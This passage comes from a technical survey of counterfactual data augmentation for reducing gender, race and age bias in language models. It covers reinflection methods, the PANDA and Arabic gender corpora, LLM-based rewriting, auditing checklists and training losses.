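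In the Spanish example, the tag of *ingeniero* is fixed as feminine. Suppose ψ is 10 when an article and noun agree and 0.5 when they don't (both values are illustrative). Leaving *el* masculine then scores 2.7 × 0.5 = 1.35, and making it feminine scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the feminine tag gets a probability of 10/11.35, or 88%. The same calculation, with different tables, applies to *alemán*, which modifies the noun, and to *experto*, the predicate whose subject is the noun. *Es* and *muy* have no gender, so they don't change. The inflection model then produces *la*, *alemana* and *experta*.

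Trying every combination would be impractical for longer sentences. The test sentences averaged 37 words, and if each of the other 36 words could be masculine or feminine, there would be about 69 billion combinations. Because the links form a tree without loops, an algorithm called belief propagation can find the best combination exactly by passing scores along the branches. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the sentence.

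### How often the endings come out right

To test the method, Zmigrod and colleagues compared its output with the sentences native speakers had rewritten by hand. They also wrote simple agreement rules for each language as a baseline. Precision (P) is the share of the program's changes that were correct, recall (R) is the share of the necessary changes that it made, and F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). The scores below exclude the noun the program was told to change.

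| Language and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, simple rules | 97.0 | 51.5 | 67.2 | 86.3 |
| Spanish, random field | 92.7 | 74.0 | 82.3 | 89.5 |
| Hebrew, simple rules | 89.0 | 40.1 | 55.3 | 83.6 |
| Hebrew, random field | 87.1 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 86.8 |

A neural version of ψ, which shares what it learns across types of link, scored almost the same, with an F1 of 82.3 for Spanish and 73.1 for Hebrew.

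The method produced the correct form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, but these shares include words that didn't need to change. The precision, recall and accuracy figures together imply that only about a fifth of the tags in the test needed to change, so a program that changed only the noun would get about 80% of the tags right. Recall is more informative. The method missed about one in four necessary changes in Spanish and more than one in three in Hebrew. If the misses were random, a Spanish sentence that needed three changes besides the noun would be fully correct only about 40% of the time.

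Articles and adjectives next to the noun are easy to change correctly, but words further away that refer to the same person are difficult, as in *él es un ingeniero y escritor* (he is an engineer and writer). Two nouns joined by "and" usually name different people or things and needn't share a gender, so the model learns only a weak preference for matching them. Suppose *ingeniero* has been changed to *ingeniera*. If ψ were 1.2 for two nouns that agree and 1 for two that don't, leaving *escritor* masculine would score 2.7 and changing it would score only 1.2. The result would be *una ingeniera y escritor*, a female engineer and male writer.

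The model uses only parts of speech and links, not the words themselves, and has no information about which words refer to the same person. Adding links between such words would create loops, and belief propagation would no longer give an exact answer. For the same reason, the Spanish version fails to convert nouns that modify other nouns or serve as indirect objects. Lowering α would change more words but also raise the risk of changing the gender of another person in the sentence.

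### The effect on stereotypes

Zmigrod and colleagues then applied the method to a million Wikipedia sentences each in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. When a sentence mentioned several people, they generated a version for every combination of genders. They trained language models on the results and compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms of phrases such as "the good engineer". They measured stereotyping as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so zero means both forms are equally likely.

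| Start of sentence | Log probability: original text | After plain swapping | After reinflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *La ingeniera buena* | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

For this phrase, plain swapping hardly changed the gap between masculine and feminine, and it made the ungrammatical mixture more likely than either correct phrase. After reinflection, the gap fell from 3.7 to 2.0. With natural logarithms, this means the masculine phrase went from about 41 times as likely as the feminine one to about 7 times as likely.

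The method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across the four languages, but the factor ranged from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish, so the average is a poor guide to results in a fifth language. The phrases also used only four adjectives (good, bad, smart and beautiful), directly beside the noun, where reinflection is easiest. Hebrew was an exception to the abstract's claim that the method does not reduce grammaticality. In Hebrew, the method preserved grammar no better than plain swapping did, which is unsurprising given its lower recall there.

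### What the method presupposes

None of this requires paired sentences for training, but it does require a good deal of earlier work on the language.

| Resource | Purpose | What Zmigrod and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank, a collection of grammatically analysed sentences | Learning which words agree | 5,241 training sentences for Hebrew, 12,837 for Italian, 14,187 for Spanish, 14,554 for French |
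| Parser and morphological analyser | Analysing new text | Existing programs, run on a million sentences per language |
| Inflection model | Writing the new word forms | Accuracy from 93% (French) to 98% (Italian) |
| Lexicon of nouns for people | Deciding which nouns to change | From 95 pairs in Hebrew to 259 in Spanish |
| Native speakers | Writing correct answers for the test | 111 Hebrew and 136 Spanish sentences |

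The lexicon came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and the researchers corrected it by hand. Some words in it are still ambiguous. *Alemán* can mean a German man or the German language, so the program might turn *El alemán es difícil* (German is difficult) into *La alemana es difícil* (the German woman is difficult). The lexicon also limits how much text the method can balance. Only 7% of French sentences and 10% of Italian sentences contained a noun that the program recognised as referring to a person, compared with 20% in Spanish and Hebrew.

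Errors accumulate from one tool to the next. If the parser attaches an adjective to the wrong noun, the random field will make it agree with that noun, and the inflection model will then produce the wrong form. Many languages lack at least one of these tools, and where the tools exist, their quality varies.

### Pairs for machine translation

A translation system that works from English needs counterfactual pairs in which both languages change. Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, built such pairs for French, Spanish and Italian. They took sentences of at most 20 words from their systems' training data, each with exactly one gendered English pronoun and one noun for a profession. They swapped the pronoun in the English sentence, changed the profession noun in the other language, and used the random field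 to find the words that had to agree with that noun.

The method needed several fixes. In French and Italian, the random field rarely marked articles for change, so the researchers themselves marked every article attached to the noun. The inflection model handled articles poorly and often left the profession noun unchanged, so they looked up both in a dictionary and kept the model mainly for adjectives. They also wrote rules for contractions, such as changing Spanish *de el* to *del*. French, Italian and Spanish are major European languages with good tools, yet each still needed specific work.

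The resulting dataset had 413 sentence pairs for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian, compared with the 35 to 135 million used to train the original systems. Naik and colleagues trained the systems further on the new pairs and tested them on WinoMT, a set of English sentences that each mention two people and use a pronoun to show the gender of one of them. The score is the percentage of translations that give that person the right gender.

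| Extra training data | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 53.5 | 41.2 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 77.2 | 70.6 | 57.3 |
| Handwritten sentences | 76.8 | 78.2 | 56.8 |
| Handwritten sentences and a random sample of ordinary text | 75.9 | 72.2 | 55.8 |
| All three | 78.8 | 75.1 | 60.2 |

The combination improved accuracy by 23 points in Spanish, 21.6 in French and 19 in Italian, with little loss of general translation quality. But the counterfactual pairs account for only part of the gain. The handwritten set contains 388 sentences, such as "The logistician finished his work" and "The logistician finished her work", which people translated into each language. On its own, it did about as well as the counterfactual pairs in Spanish and Italian, and better in French. It lowered general translation quality somewhat, but adding ordinary text recovered most of the loss.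 For a language with translators but no treebank, a few hundred handwritten sentences look like the better place to start.

The counterfactual pairs also introduced a new error in French, where systems trained on them sometimes translated "she" as *il* (he). In one faulty pair, "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing" became "she pays nothing" in English, but the French became *Si la cliente n'aime pas la photographie, il ne paie rien*. The random field had changed the noun but missed the pronoun, for the same reason that it misses *escritor*. In other pairs, the English pronoun and the profession noun referred to different people, so the gender change applied to one person in English and another in French. The error didn't appear in Spanish or Italian, probably because both languages often omit the subject pronoun.

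WinoMT does not detect some of this damage because it checks the gender of only one person per sentence. In "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car", the retrained French systems made both the hairdresser and the driver female. Naik and colleagues saw this often in all three languages, and suspect that the systems had learned to copy the gender of any pronoun instead of identifying whom it refers to.

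### The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus

People who know the language can avoid most of these errors by writing the second version themselves. The largest such effort described here is in Arabic, where verbs, nouns and adjectives all mark gender. For *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0*, Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2021) hired professional linguists through an annotation firm to rewrite sentences from film and television subtitles.

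The corpus covers the gender of the speaker and the listener. Translating "I am a doctor and you are a nurse" into Arabic requires choosing a gender for both people, and machine translation often produces a male doctor and a female nurse. The linguists marked whose gender was shown by the wording of each sentence, then wrote versions for the other gender combinations, giving up to four versions in total. They could change endings or replace words, but had to keep the same number of words. A program could then line up the versions and label each word, since a word that is identical in all of them doesn't depend on anyone's gender.

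The guidelines also covered cases that a program would probably get wrong. The linguists were to leave names unchanged, even those strongly associated with one gender. In "You are my husband", they were to treat the listener as male but not assume that the speaker was a woman.

After removing faulty sentences, the team had 58,035 originals. About 64% contained no word that depended on the gender of the speaker or listener, and the linguists rewrote the other 21,055. The corpus has 80,326 sentences, counting all versions. Of the changed words, 96.9% were new forms of the same word, and the rest were different words, such as "my mom" for "my dad". A dictionary of opposites would therefore be a poor substitute for reinflection in Arabic. Some sentences need no change because written Arabic usually omits short vowels. For example, "What's your name?" is written the same way for a man and a woman,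 although the pronunciation differs.

People largely agree on how to rewrite a sentence. For *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and colleagues, 2022), a competition based on the corpus, two annotators worked on the same 500 sentences and produced identical rewrites in 96.2% of cases. Programs trained on the corpus did less well. On F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, the best of five teams scored 75.4, while the existing system from *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (2022) scored 87.8. Punctuation errors caused much of the teams' difficulty. When the organisers ignored punctuation, one team's score rose from 55.5 to 87.0.

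The corpus addresses a narrower problem than the random field does. It covers only "I", "we" and "you", so it has no versions of a sentence that describes an engineer in the third person. Developers can use it to train a program that adapts text to its user, but removing a stereotype about engineers would require additional third-person sentences.

### Large language models as reinflection tools

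A large language model can do all four steps from a written instruction, with no separate parser or treebank. Early results were poor. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT had to translate 50 English sentences into Italian with every possible gender alternative. It got 16 entirely right, and all the alternatives it left out were feminine. Some of the alternatives it added were wrong, including translations of "mother" as "father" and "brother".

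Better instructions improved the results considerably. In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite Spanish and Italian translations for a male or female speaker, so that *soy profesor* (I am a teacher) becomes *soy profesora*. When given ten examples and told to reason step by step, GPT-4 produced the right forms for the speaker 94% of the time in Spanish and 93% in Italian. Without the reasoning, it sometimes changed the gender of other people in the sentence too.

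This was accurate enough for large-scale training. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the translations of 2 million recorded utterances, far more than they could have paid human translators to rewrite. After further training on these rewrites, their speech translation system used the correct feminine forms for female speakers 87% of the time in Spanish, up from 10%, and 85% in Italian, up from 9%. Its accuracy on masculine forms fell only slightly.

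French results suggest that such models are better at endings than at choosing words. *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) replaced masculine plurals with neutral collective nouns. *Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal* (avid readers fund the newspaper) becomes *Le lectorat assidu finance le journal* (the avid readership funds the newspaper), so the article, adjective and verb also become singular. Sentences left unchanged differed from the human rewrites in 12.5% of words. Without help, Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, reduced this only to 12.3%, often because it chose an unsuitable collective noun or invented one. When the prompt supplied the right noun from a dictionary of 315 entries, the figure fell to 4.5%, close to the 3.8% of a program with handwritten rules. A local word list can therefore be valuable even when a model handles the grammar.

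Outside the largest languages, models can get inflection itself wrong. *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 mostly uncommon Modern Greek words. Some items asked for one form, and others asked for a whole set, such as all the cases of a noun, and counted as correct only if every form was right. Qwen3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model, got 63% of items right. Two smaller models built specifically for Greek, Krikri and Meltemi, got 30% and 14%, although they could pick the correct form from four options about 80% of the time. The researchers then trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B further, partly on Greek inflection but not on the test words, and it scored 84%.

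MORFES tests single words, so it does not directly measure how well models rewrite whole sentences, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Still, a model that cannot produce the feminine form of an unusual adjective will not correctly rewrite a sentence that needs that form. The gap between recognising and producing forms also matters to anyone checking the output, because a model that chooses well between ready-made sentences may do much worse at writing its own.

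Evidence on less-resourced languages is more indirect. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, asked open models to edit sentences in six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, so that a classifier would give them a different label. The edits changed the topic or argument instead of the group mentioned. The most common failure was copying the original text, and some outputs mixed languages. In a corpus of counterfactual pairs, an unchanged copy would be easy to miss and would add another example of the original bias.

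The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, and their error rates in Spanish, Italian and French are probably lower than these figures. It would be risky to assume the same for a language with little training text. The simplest safeguard is to have native speakers rewrite about a hundred sentences and compare the model's versions with theirs, as Zmigrod and colleagues did.

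### Languages that do not mark gender

Most of this work is unnecessary in languages without gendered pronouns. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) names Turkish, Persian, Finnish and Hungarian as examples. "He is an engineer" and "she is an engineer" are the same sentence in each of them, so swapping the gender would only add a duplicate. First names and words such as "mother" can still indicate gender, and a system translating into English has to choose a pronoun, which it often does according to a stereotype.

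For text that stays within such a language, many of the useful pairs will differ in other attributes, such as religion, ethnicity or region. These swaps can also need reinflection, though usually less. In Turkish, the vowel in a suffix depends on the vowels before it, so "Muslims" is *Müslümanlar* but "Jews" is *Yahudiler*. A program that replaced only the stem would wrongly write *Yahudilar*, but the surrounding words could usually stay as they are.

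## Having people or models rewrite the text

Term lists and reinflection programs change a text word by word, so they make mistakes when the right change depends on the meaning of the whole passage. A person who reads the passage first will avoid most of these mistakes, and a model can learn to do the same from enough human rewrites. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) introduced PANDA, the first large set of such rewrites in English. Over five months, 524 English-speaking crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages.

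### Building PANDA

PANDA has three axes: gender, age, and race or ethnicity. The gender groups are men, women, and people who are non-binary or whose gender the text doesn't specify. Age has four bands and a label for adults of unspecified age. The six racial and ethnic groups come from the United States Census: White, Black, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Native American or Alaska Native, and Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. These categories fit most other countries poorly. The Census counts people of Arab descent as white, which is contentious even in the United States, and "Asian" covers more than half of the world's population.

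The source texts came from Wikipedia, books, film reviews and several language-understanding datasets. Most passages in such sources mention no group, so the researchers ranked them with a score:

score(s) = (m₀ × named entities in s + m₁ × listed terms in s) / length of s

The 785 listed terms are words and names that indicate gender, race or age. A separate program finds named entities, such as people and places. The weights m₀ and m₁ are adjustable. With both set to 1, a 20-word passage with one named entity and three listed terms scores 0.2. The ranking let through many unsuitable passages, which workers could reject later. It probably also missed passages that refer to a group only in words outside the list.

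Each passage then went through three stages, with a different worker at each:

1. A worker marks the words that reveal gender, race or age, or reports that there are none.
2. Another worker picks the group for each marked word from a menu. "King", for example, refers to a man.
3. Another worker receives one marked word and a new group, and rewrites the passage so that every reference to that person fits the new group. The rest should stay as close to the original as possible.

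In one passage from the third stage, King James had a daughter, and the worker was told to change "king" from man to woman. The worker should change the king's title, name and pronouns, but not the daughter's gender.

Workers had to qualify separately for each stage. A group of 163 who did well produced about 70% of the pairs, including longer Wikipedia passages. Of the rewrites, 70% change gender, about 15% change race and about 15% change age, largely because English pronouns mark gender but not race or age.

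When several people rewrote the same sentence, they agreed on about 95% of the words. This figure overstates their agreement about what to change, because most words in a rewrite stay the same. Two people who disagreed about all three changed words in a 20-word sentence would still agree on 85% of it. Only about 74% of complete rewrites matched the most common version. Some of this variation is harmless, since "Queen Victoria" can become either "King Victor" or "King Jacob".

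Workers who described themselves as white wrote about 38% of the rewrites, while those who described themselves as Black or Asian wrote just over 2% each. Nearly half came from people who didn't answer the question about race. Qian and colleagues had worried that workers would be worse at writing about groups other than their own. They noticed few such problems but did not check systematically.

### The expert audit

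Four experts examined a sample of 300 pairs, with two experts for each pair. The figures below include a problem if either expert noted it, and one pair can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of pairs | Example from PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a known fact | 44.7% | "Queen Victoria" becomes "King Victor" |
| Incomplete or incorrect rewrite | 25.7% | "In her second year he neglected his medical studies" |
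| Wrong word marked in the first stage | 18.7% | "Australian" marked as a race |
| Typing errors and unnatural wording | 18.0% | "Her parents" becomes "Her young adult parents" |
| No change where one was due | 3.7% | A two-year-old stays two although the target is an adult |

Qian and colleagues accept the factual changes as a consequence of the method, but they warn against using it on data for detecting misinformation. The incomplete rewrites are more worrying. The sentence about medical studies comes from a passage about Charles Darwin, in which the worker changed one pronoun and missed several others. Following every pronoun through a long passage is tiring, and missing some leaves a text that mixes two genders for one person.

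A few rewrites were offensive. For example, "white supremacy" became "cherokee supremacy", which presents a historically oppressed people as the oppressor. The researchers tried to find such cases with a toxicity classifier, but it mostly flagged passages with violent or explicit content that harmed no particular group. They then reviewed the changed phrases by hand and removed 43 examples.

### Training a model on the pairs

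PANDA's main purpose was to train a rewriting model. The model takes a passage s, a word w in it and a target group a, and learns the probability of each possible rewrite s′:

P(s′ | s, w, a)

The model's input is the word, the target group, a separator and then the passage. Given "her", "man" and a passage about Queen Victoria, the model should return the same passage about a king. Qian and colleagues started from BART, an existing model with 406 million parameters, and trained it further on PANDA. This took about four hours on eight graphics processors, so nearly all the effort went into the human work. They used the resulting model to rewrite the training text for a new language model, FairBERTa.

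To test the rewriting model, they compared its output and that of two rule-based tools, AugLy and TextFlint, with human rewrites.

| Method | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | Word edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on PANDA | 86.7 | 90.9 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 87.2 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 78.3 | 9.25 |

BLEU and ROUGE-2 measure how many short word sequences the output shares with the human version, and 100 is the maximum. The last column gives the average number of words to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the human version. The scores are all fairly high because most words stay the same. On a separate set of passages, the model's rewrites scored 88.0 on BLEU even against the original passages. The comparison with the human versions favors the trained model a little because it learned from the same kind of human rewrites.

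The rules fail on the sentence "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". AugLy's version begins "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek" and ends with "next to him". TextFlint leaves the sentence unchanged. The trained model changes "she" to "he" and the first "her" to "his", but keeps the last "her", which refers to the friend. Part-of-speech tags would prevent "him friends cheek" but would not show that the last pronoun refers to someone else.

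Rules also work poorly for non-binary pronouns, because "they" needs a different verb form from "he". Replacing only the pronoun in "he already is thinking" gives "they already is thinking". The rule must also change the verb, which can be several words away.

The trained model makes mistakes of its own, such as "A Asian Austin Powers". It also rewrites only one person at a time. In one example, a commander called Torii becomes a woman called Tara and "his men" becomes "her men", so the gender of the men doesn't change. Such a change suits pairs of texts that should differ in only one respect, but a developer who wanted to balance every mention of gender in a corpus would have to run the model repeatedly.

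### Making the training pairs automatically

Human rewrites are expensive, and every new language needs its own. Tokpo and Calders therefore tried to train a rewriting model on pairs that other programs had made and corrected. Their 2023 method has four steps:

1. Swap words and names with the program of Hall Maudslay and colleagues.
2. Use ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that don't belong, to find unlikely words and blank them out. "Spinster" in "Spinster of Science" is one candidate.
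3. Have BART fill the blanks from the context.
4. Discard any text that a classifier still assigns to the original gender.

They then train another copy of BART on the corrected pairs, with the loss

L = L(rewrite) + L(gender)

L(rewrite) is small when the model reproduces the corrected text, and L(gender) is small when a separate classifier assigns the output to the other gender.

The resulting model handled "himself" and "herself", which the word list lacked. On professional biographies, its rewrites had almost the same perplexity as those of the name-swapping program (59.7 against 59.8). On online comments, their perplexity was much lower (92.8 against 109.5), and lower than that of the original comments. The originals contained typing errors and odd phrasing, and part of the improvement may come from the model correcting these. The rewrites would then differ from the originals in more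 than gender.

Some of the changes affect the meaning. In one biography, a woman's "Bachelor of Nursing" became a man's "Master of Nursing", which raised the degree as well as changing the gender. Such errors could add a new bias if they happened more often in one direction. Tokpo and Calders checked samples themselves but had no outside evaluators.

The rewritten text was more fluent than name-swapped text, but it did not reliably produce fairer classifiers. The researchers trained classifiers on the rewritten data and measured the gap between men and women in the true positive rate, the share of positive cases that a classifier correctly finds. For biographies, the gap was 0.043, compared with 0.045 after name swapping. For detecting toxic comments, it was 0.039, compared with 0.021 after name swapping.

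*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) also removes most of the work of writing a term list. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he". BERT represents each occurrence of these words as a list of numbers, and a classifier learns to tell the female occurrences from the male ones. The program then runs the classifier on the rest of the corpus to find other gendered words.

To find a word's counterpart, a second network converts the numbers that represent the word into a new list in which only the first k entries should depend on gender. The program replaces these entries with their average for the other gender, converts the list back and finds the corresponding word. It does this for many occurrences of the original word and keeps the most frequent result. The resulting word pairs include sensible ones such as "heiress" and "heir", but also "Jesus" and "Mary", and "sir" and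 "lady". First names still come from Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list, so the method is not fully automatic.

FairFlow then corrects the swapped text with ELECTRA and BART as before. Without this correction, perplexity was higher. On biographies, it was 43.5 for plain swaps and 47.6 for a BART model trained on those swaps, because the model copied their errors, compared with 39.9 for FairFlow. But the automatic word list left a larger gap in true positive rates on online comments, at 0.040, compared with 0.005 for a version with a handmade list. Tokpo and Calders evaluated FairFlow only on binary gender in English, with one religious example as an illustration.

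### Turning edited representations back into text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, do without term lists and rewrite pairs altogether. They convert a text s into a list of numbers, change the part related to gender, and convert the result back into text:

s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

Here enc is the model that produces the numbers, and f is the edit. One version of f shifts the numbers for female biographies so that their mean and variance match those for male biographies, or the reverse. A stronger version, MiMiC+, shifts them further in the same direction. In the last step, a model generates a text, compares its numbers with the target, and repeatedly revises the text to bring the two closer.

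The edits usually changed the apparent gender. After the standard version of the edits, human readers took 82% of the originally female biographies to be about men, up from 3% before editing, and 86% of the originally male ones to be about women, up from 10%.

But other details changed too. A biography of a Florida lawyer called Barry Wax mentioned no specialty. In the female version, Ms. Wax practised several kinds of law, including family law, and in the MiMiC+ version she practised only family law. When male doctors became female, "Dr." often became "Ms". Some of these changes come from the imperfect conversion back into text, which can alter places and numbers even without an edit. The stereotyped changes are evidence of what the model associates with gender, but they make the texts poor counterfactual pairs.

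Even so, adding the texts to the training data of a classifier that predicts professions reduced bias. With MiMiC+, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 14.3 to 10.6 points, and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.8%. Deleting pronouns and other gender markers reduced the gap to 11.2 points, with an accuracy of 85.3%, so the more elaborate MiMiC+ was only slightly better.

### Adding context with a larger model

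Plain word swapping can damage a model's general language ability. Parihar and colleagues attribute this to training text that has drifted too far from what the model saw before. Their method, Context-CDA, uses a larger model to make the swapped text more natural:

1. Swap the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, using an existing term list.
2. Ask Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to rephrase each swapped sentence with more context.
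3. Measure how uncertain the smaller target model is about the meaning of each result.
4. Discard the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty.
5. Fine-tune the target model, meaning train it further, on the remaining sentences.

The measure in the third step is semantic entropy. Take n rephrasings of a sentence x, and put two of them in the same group if each implies the other. If Cⱼ is the group that contains rephrasing j, then

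SE(x) ≈ −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(Cⱼ | x)

If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is about 0.69. Grouping by meaning matters because a model may spread its probability over many wordings that all mean the same thing.

The table shows results on the gender items of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The ideal score is 50 for ss and CrowS-Pairs, and 100 for lms (language ability) and icat (the combined score).

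| Model and method | ss | lms | icat | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over plain CDA is that it preserves more of the model's language ability. Plain CDA lowered BERT's language modelling score by more than 11 points, while Context-CDA lowered it by only about 1. Context-CDA's advantage on bias is much smaller, at about 1 point on StereoSet for both BERT and GPT-2. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 did slightly better with plain CDA. When the researchers trained the models for specific tasks, such as predicting professions, the two methods mostly left similar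 amounts of bias.

They also tested three other models and found broadly similar patterns, but the largest had only about 1 billion parameters. They chose the 30% cutoff after comparing it with 20% and 40% on the same two benchmarks, which may make the results look better than they are. They did not train a comparison model on expanded but unswapped sentences, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in bias comes from the swaps.

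Context-CDA also doesn't produce strict pairs. Once a larger model has added context to "she is an engineer", the result differs from the original sentence about a man in more than gender. The added context could also be stereotyped, as in the lawyer's biography, and the entropy filter would not catch this, because the target model often assigns a high probability to stereotypes.

### Giving a large model the whole task

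A developer can also ask a large model to do the whole rewrite from a written instruction. The wording matters because models tend to change too much or nothing at all. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses instructions that address both problems. The model must edit only the clauses that state the chosen attribute, look again if it finds nothing to change, and comment on whether the edited text is still coherent.

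A term list can still help. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used a large model to replace group terms in Dutch posts. This yielded 15,175 new posts when the model chose the replacements itself and 21,562 when it chose from a list. The counts don't measure the quality of the posts, but they suggest that the list helped the model find more usable swaps.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, are wary of giving a model the whole task, since it could add its own biases to the data. They give it smaller jobs that people can check, such as proposing terms for a list. A person then reviews each term and rejects any that are ambiguous or stereotyped. The researchers also exclude personal names, because a name such as Markus has Christian associations but doesn't show that the person is Christian.

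Large models make different errors than rules do. In examples from FairFlow, ChatGPT sometimes left names unchanged, especially those of public figures. This can preserve facts, but it can also make a sentence ungrammatical. Llama-3-8B turned the beauty contest "Miss Earth" into "Mister Hero". When asked to replace Catholicism with Islam in a sentence about a man who converted from Orthodoxy, it wrote that he had converted from Islam to Islam. Current models would probably avoid errors this crude, at least in English.

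| | Rules | People | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low once there is a list, but high if the language needs new grammar tools | High: 524 workers over five months for PANDA | Low per text, if a capable model exists for the language |
| Fluency | Often poor | High, apart from typing errors | High, sometimes smoother than the original |
| Groups | Only those with listed terms | Any that the workers know well | Any that the instruction names, but least reliable for groups with little training text |
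| Typical errors | Wrong meanings, wrong pronouns, missing words | Missed pronouns, awkward labels | Added details, skipped names, unchanged copies |

For most new projects in a well-resourced language, it makes sense to have a large model write the pairs and people check a sample. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used an automated pipeline of this kind to make about 2,500 pairs of prompts, but it covered only female/male and black/white, and used fixed rules to swap the gender or race words in the models' answers. Where large models are weak, human rewriting is more dependable, but repeating PANDA in another language would take a lot of work.

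### Auditing a sample of pairs

If a quarter of the pairs in a random sample of 300 are faulty, the true rate is probably within 5 percentage points of that figure. With 100 pairs, the margin is about 9 points. A random sample may still include too few pairs to measure the fault rate for a small group. In PANDA, 300 random pairs would include about 44 that change race, or about seven for each of the six racial groups. Drawing a fixed number of pairs for each group and each direction of change is better.

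A large model can do some of the checking. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a competition in which a model scored rewrites against fixed criteria and human experts spot-checked the results. But a model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the pairs, so at least two people should read the sample independently, preferably including members of the groups concerned. For each pair, they can go through the following checks:

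1. The two texts differ. A program can find exact copies before anyone starts reading.
2. The marked word refers to a person and to the intended axis. A nationality is not a race.
3. The new text refers to the requested group. One PANDA worker had to change a woman to a man but wrote "they" instead.
4. Every reference to the person has changed, including names, titles and words such as "himself".
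5. Nobody else has changed. If "she saw her husband" becomes "he saw his wife", the rewrite has changed two people.
6. Jobs, qualifications, places, numbers and tone are the same as before.
7. The text is grammatical, and a native speaker would mention the group in that way.
8. Any change to a historical or biological fact is acceptable for the intended use.
9. The rewrite has not created a slur or reversed the roles in an account of oppression.
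10. The group should make no difference to the task. Demir and colleagues label each pair as one that should get the same response, one that needs different responses, or one where either is acceptable. They train only on pairs that should get the same response.
11. The original answer still holds. "John saw his aunt" does not imply "John saw his uncle", but if the aunt becomes an uncle, the two sentences are identical and the answer changes.

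## Training on the pairs and what it achieves

Developers can use counterfactual pairs at any stage of training. The earlier the stage, the more text they have to swap and the more computing they need.

| Stage | What the pairs do | Typical scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns from rewritten text from the start | Billions of words |
| Further training | An existing model trains on balanced text, either in full or through a small add-on called an adapter | Hundreds to millions of sentences |
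| Distillation | A small model imitates a large one, whose predictions the developer has evened out across each pair | Part of the original corpus |
| Preference training and unlearning | The model learns to make the stereotyped member of a pair less likely | Thousands of pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | The model answers both versions of a prompt, and a second model scores the answers | Thousands of prompts |

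### The loss for CDA and a stricter alternative

Two-sided CDA needs no new kind of loss. It adds up the ordinary prediction loss for each text x and its swapped version x′:

L(θ) = −Σₓ [ Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + Σₜ log p(x′ₜ | x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is small when the model predicts both versions well, but it doesn't compare them, so some difference in how well it predicts them can remain. This is especially true if the model is trained on balanced text only briefly after long training on skewed text.

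A developer can therefore add a penalty for treating the two versions differently. Demir and colleagues use one in a method they call response matching:

L = L(task) + λ · average over t of D(qₜ, q′ₜ)

L(task) is the loss for whatever else the model is learning, which could be the CDA loss above. The lists qₜ and q′ₜ give the probability of each possible next word after the two versions of a prompt, each followed by the same partial answer. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two lists are identical and at most about 0.69. The weight λ was 0.1 in the experiments.

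Suppose a model can continue "She works as a" with "nurse" (probability 0.8) or "engineer" (0.2), and has the opposite probabilities after "He works as a". D is then 0.19, which adds about 0.02 to the loss. D falls to 0 if both words get a probability of 0.5 after each phrase, or if "nurse" gets 0.8 after both. The penalty only makes the predictions match, so the other part of the loss has to keep them sensible. The penalty also discourages harmless differences, such as using "her" in an answer about a woman and "his" in an answer about a man.

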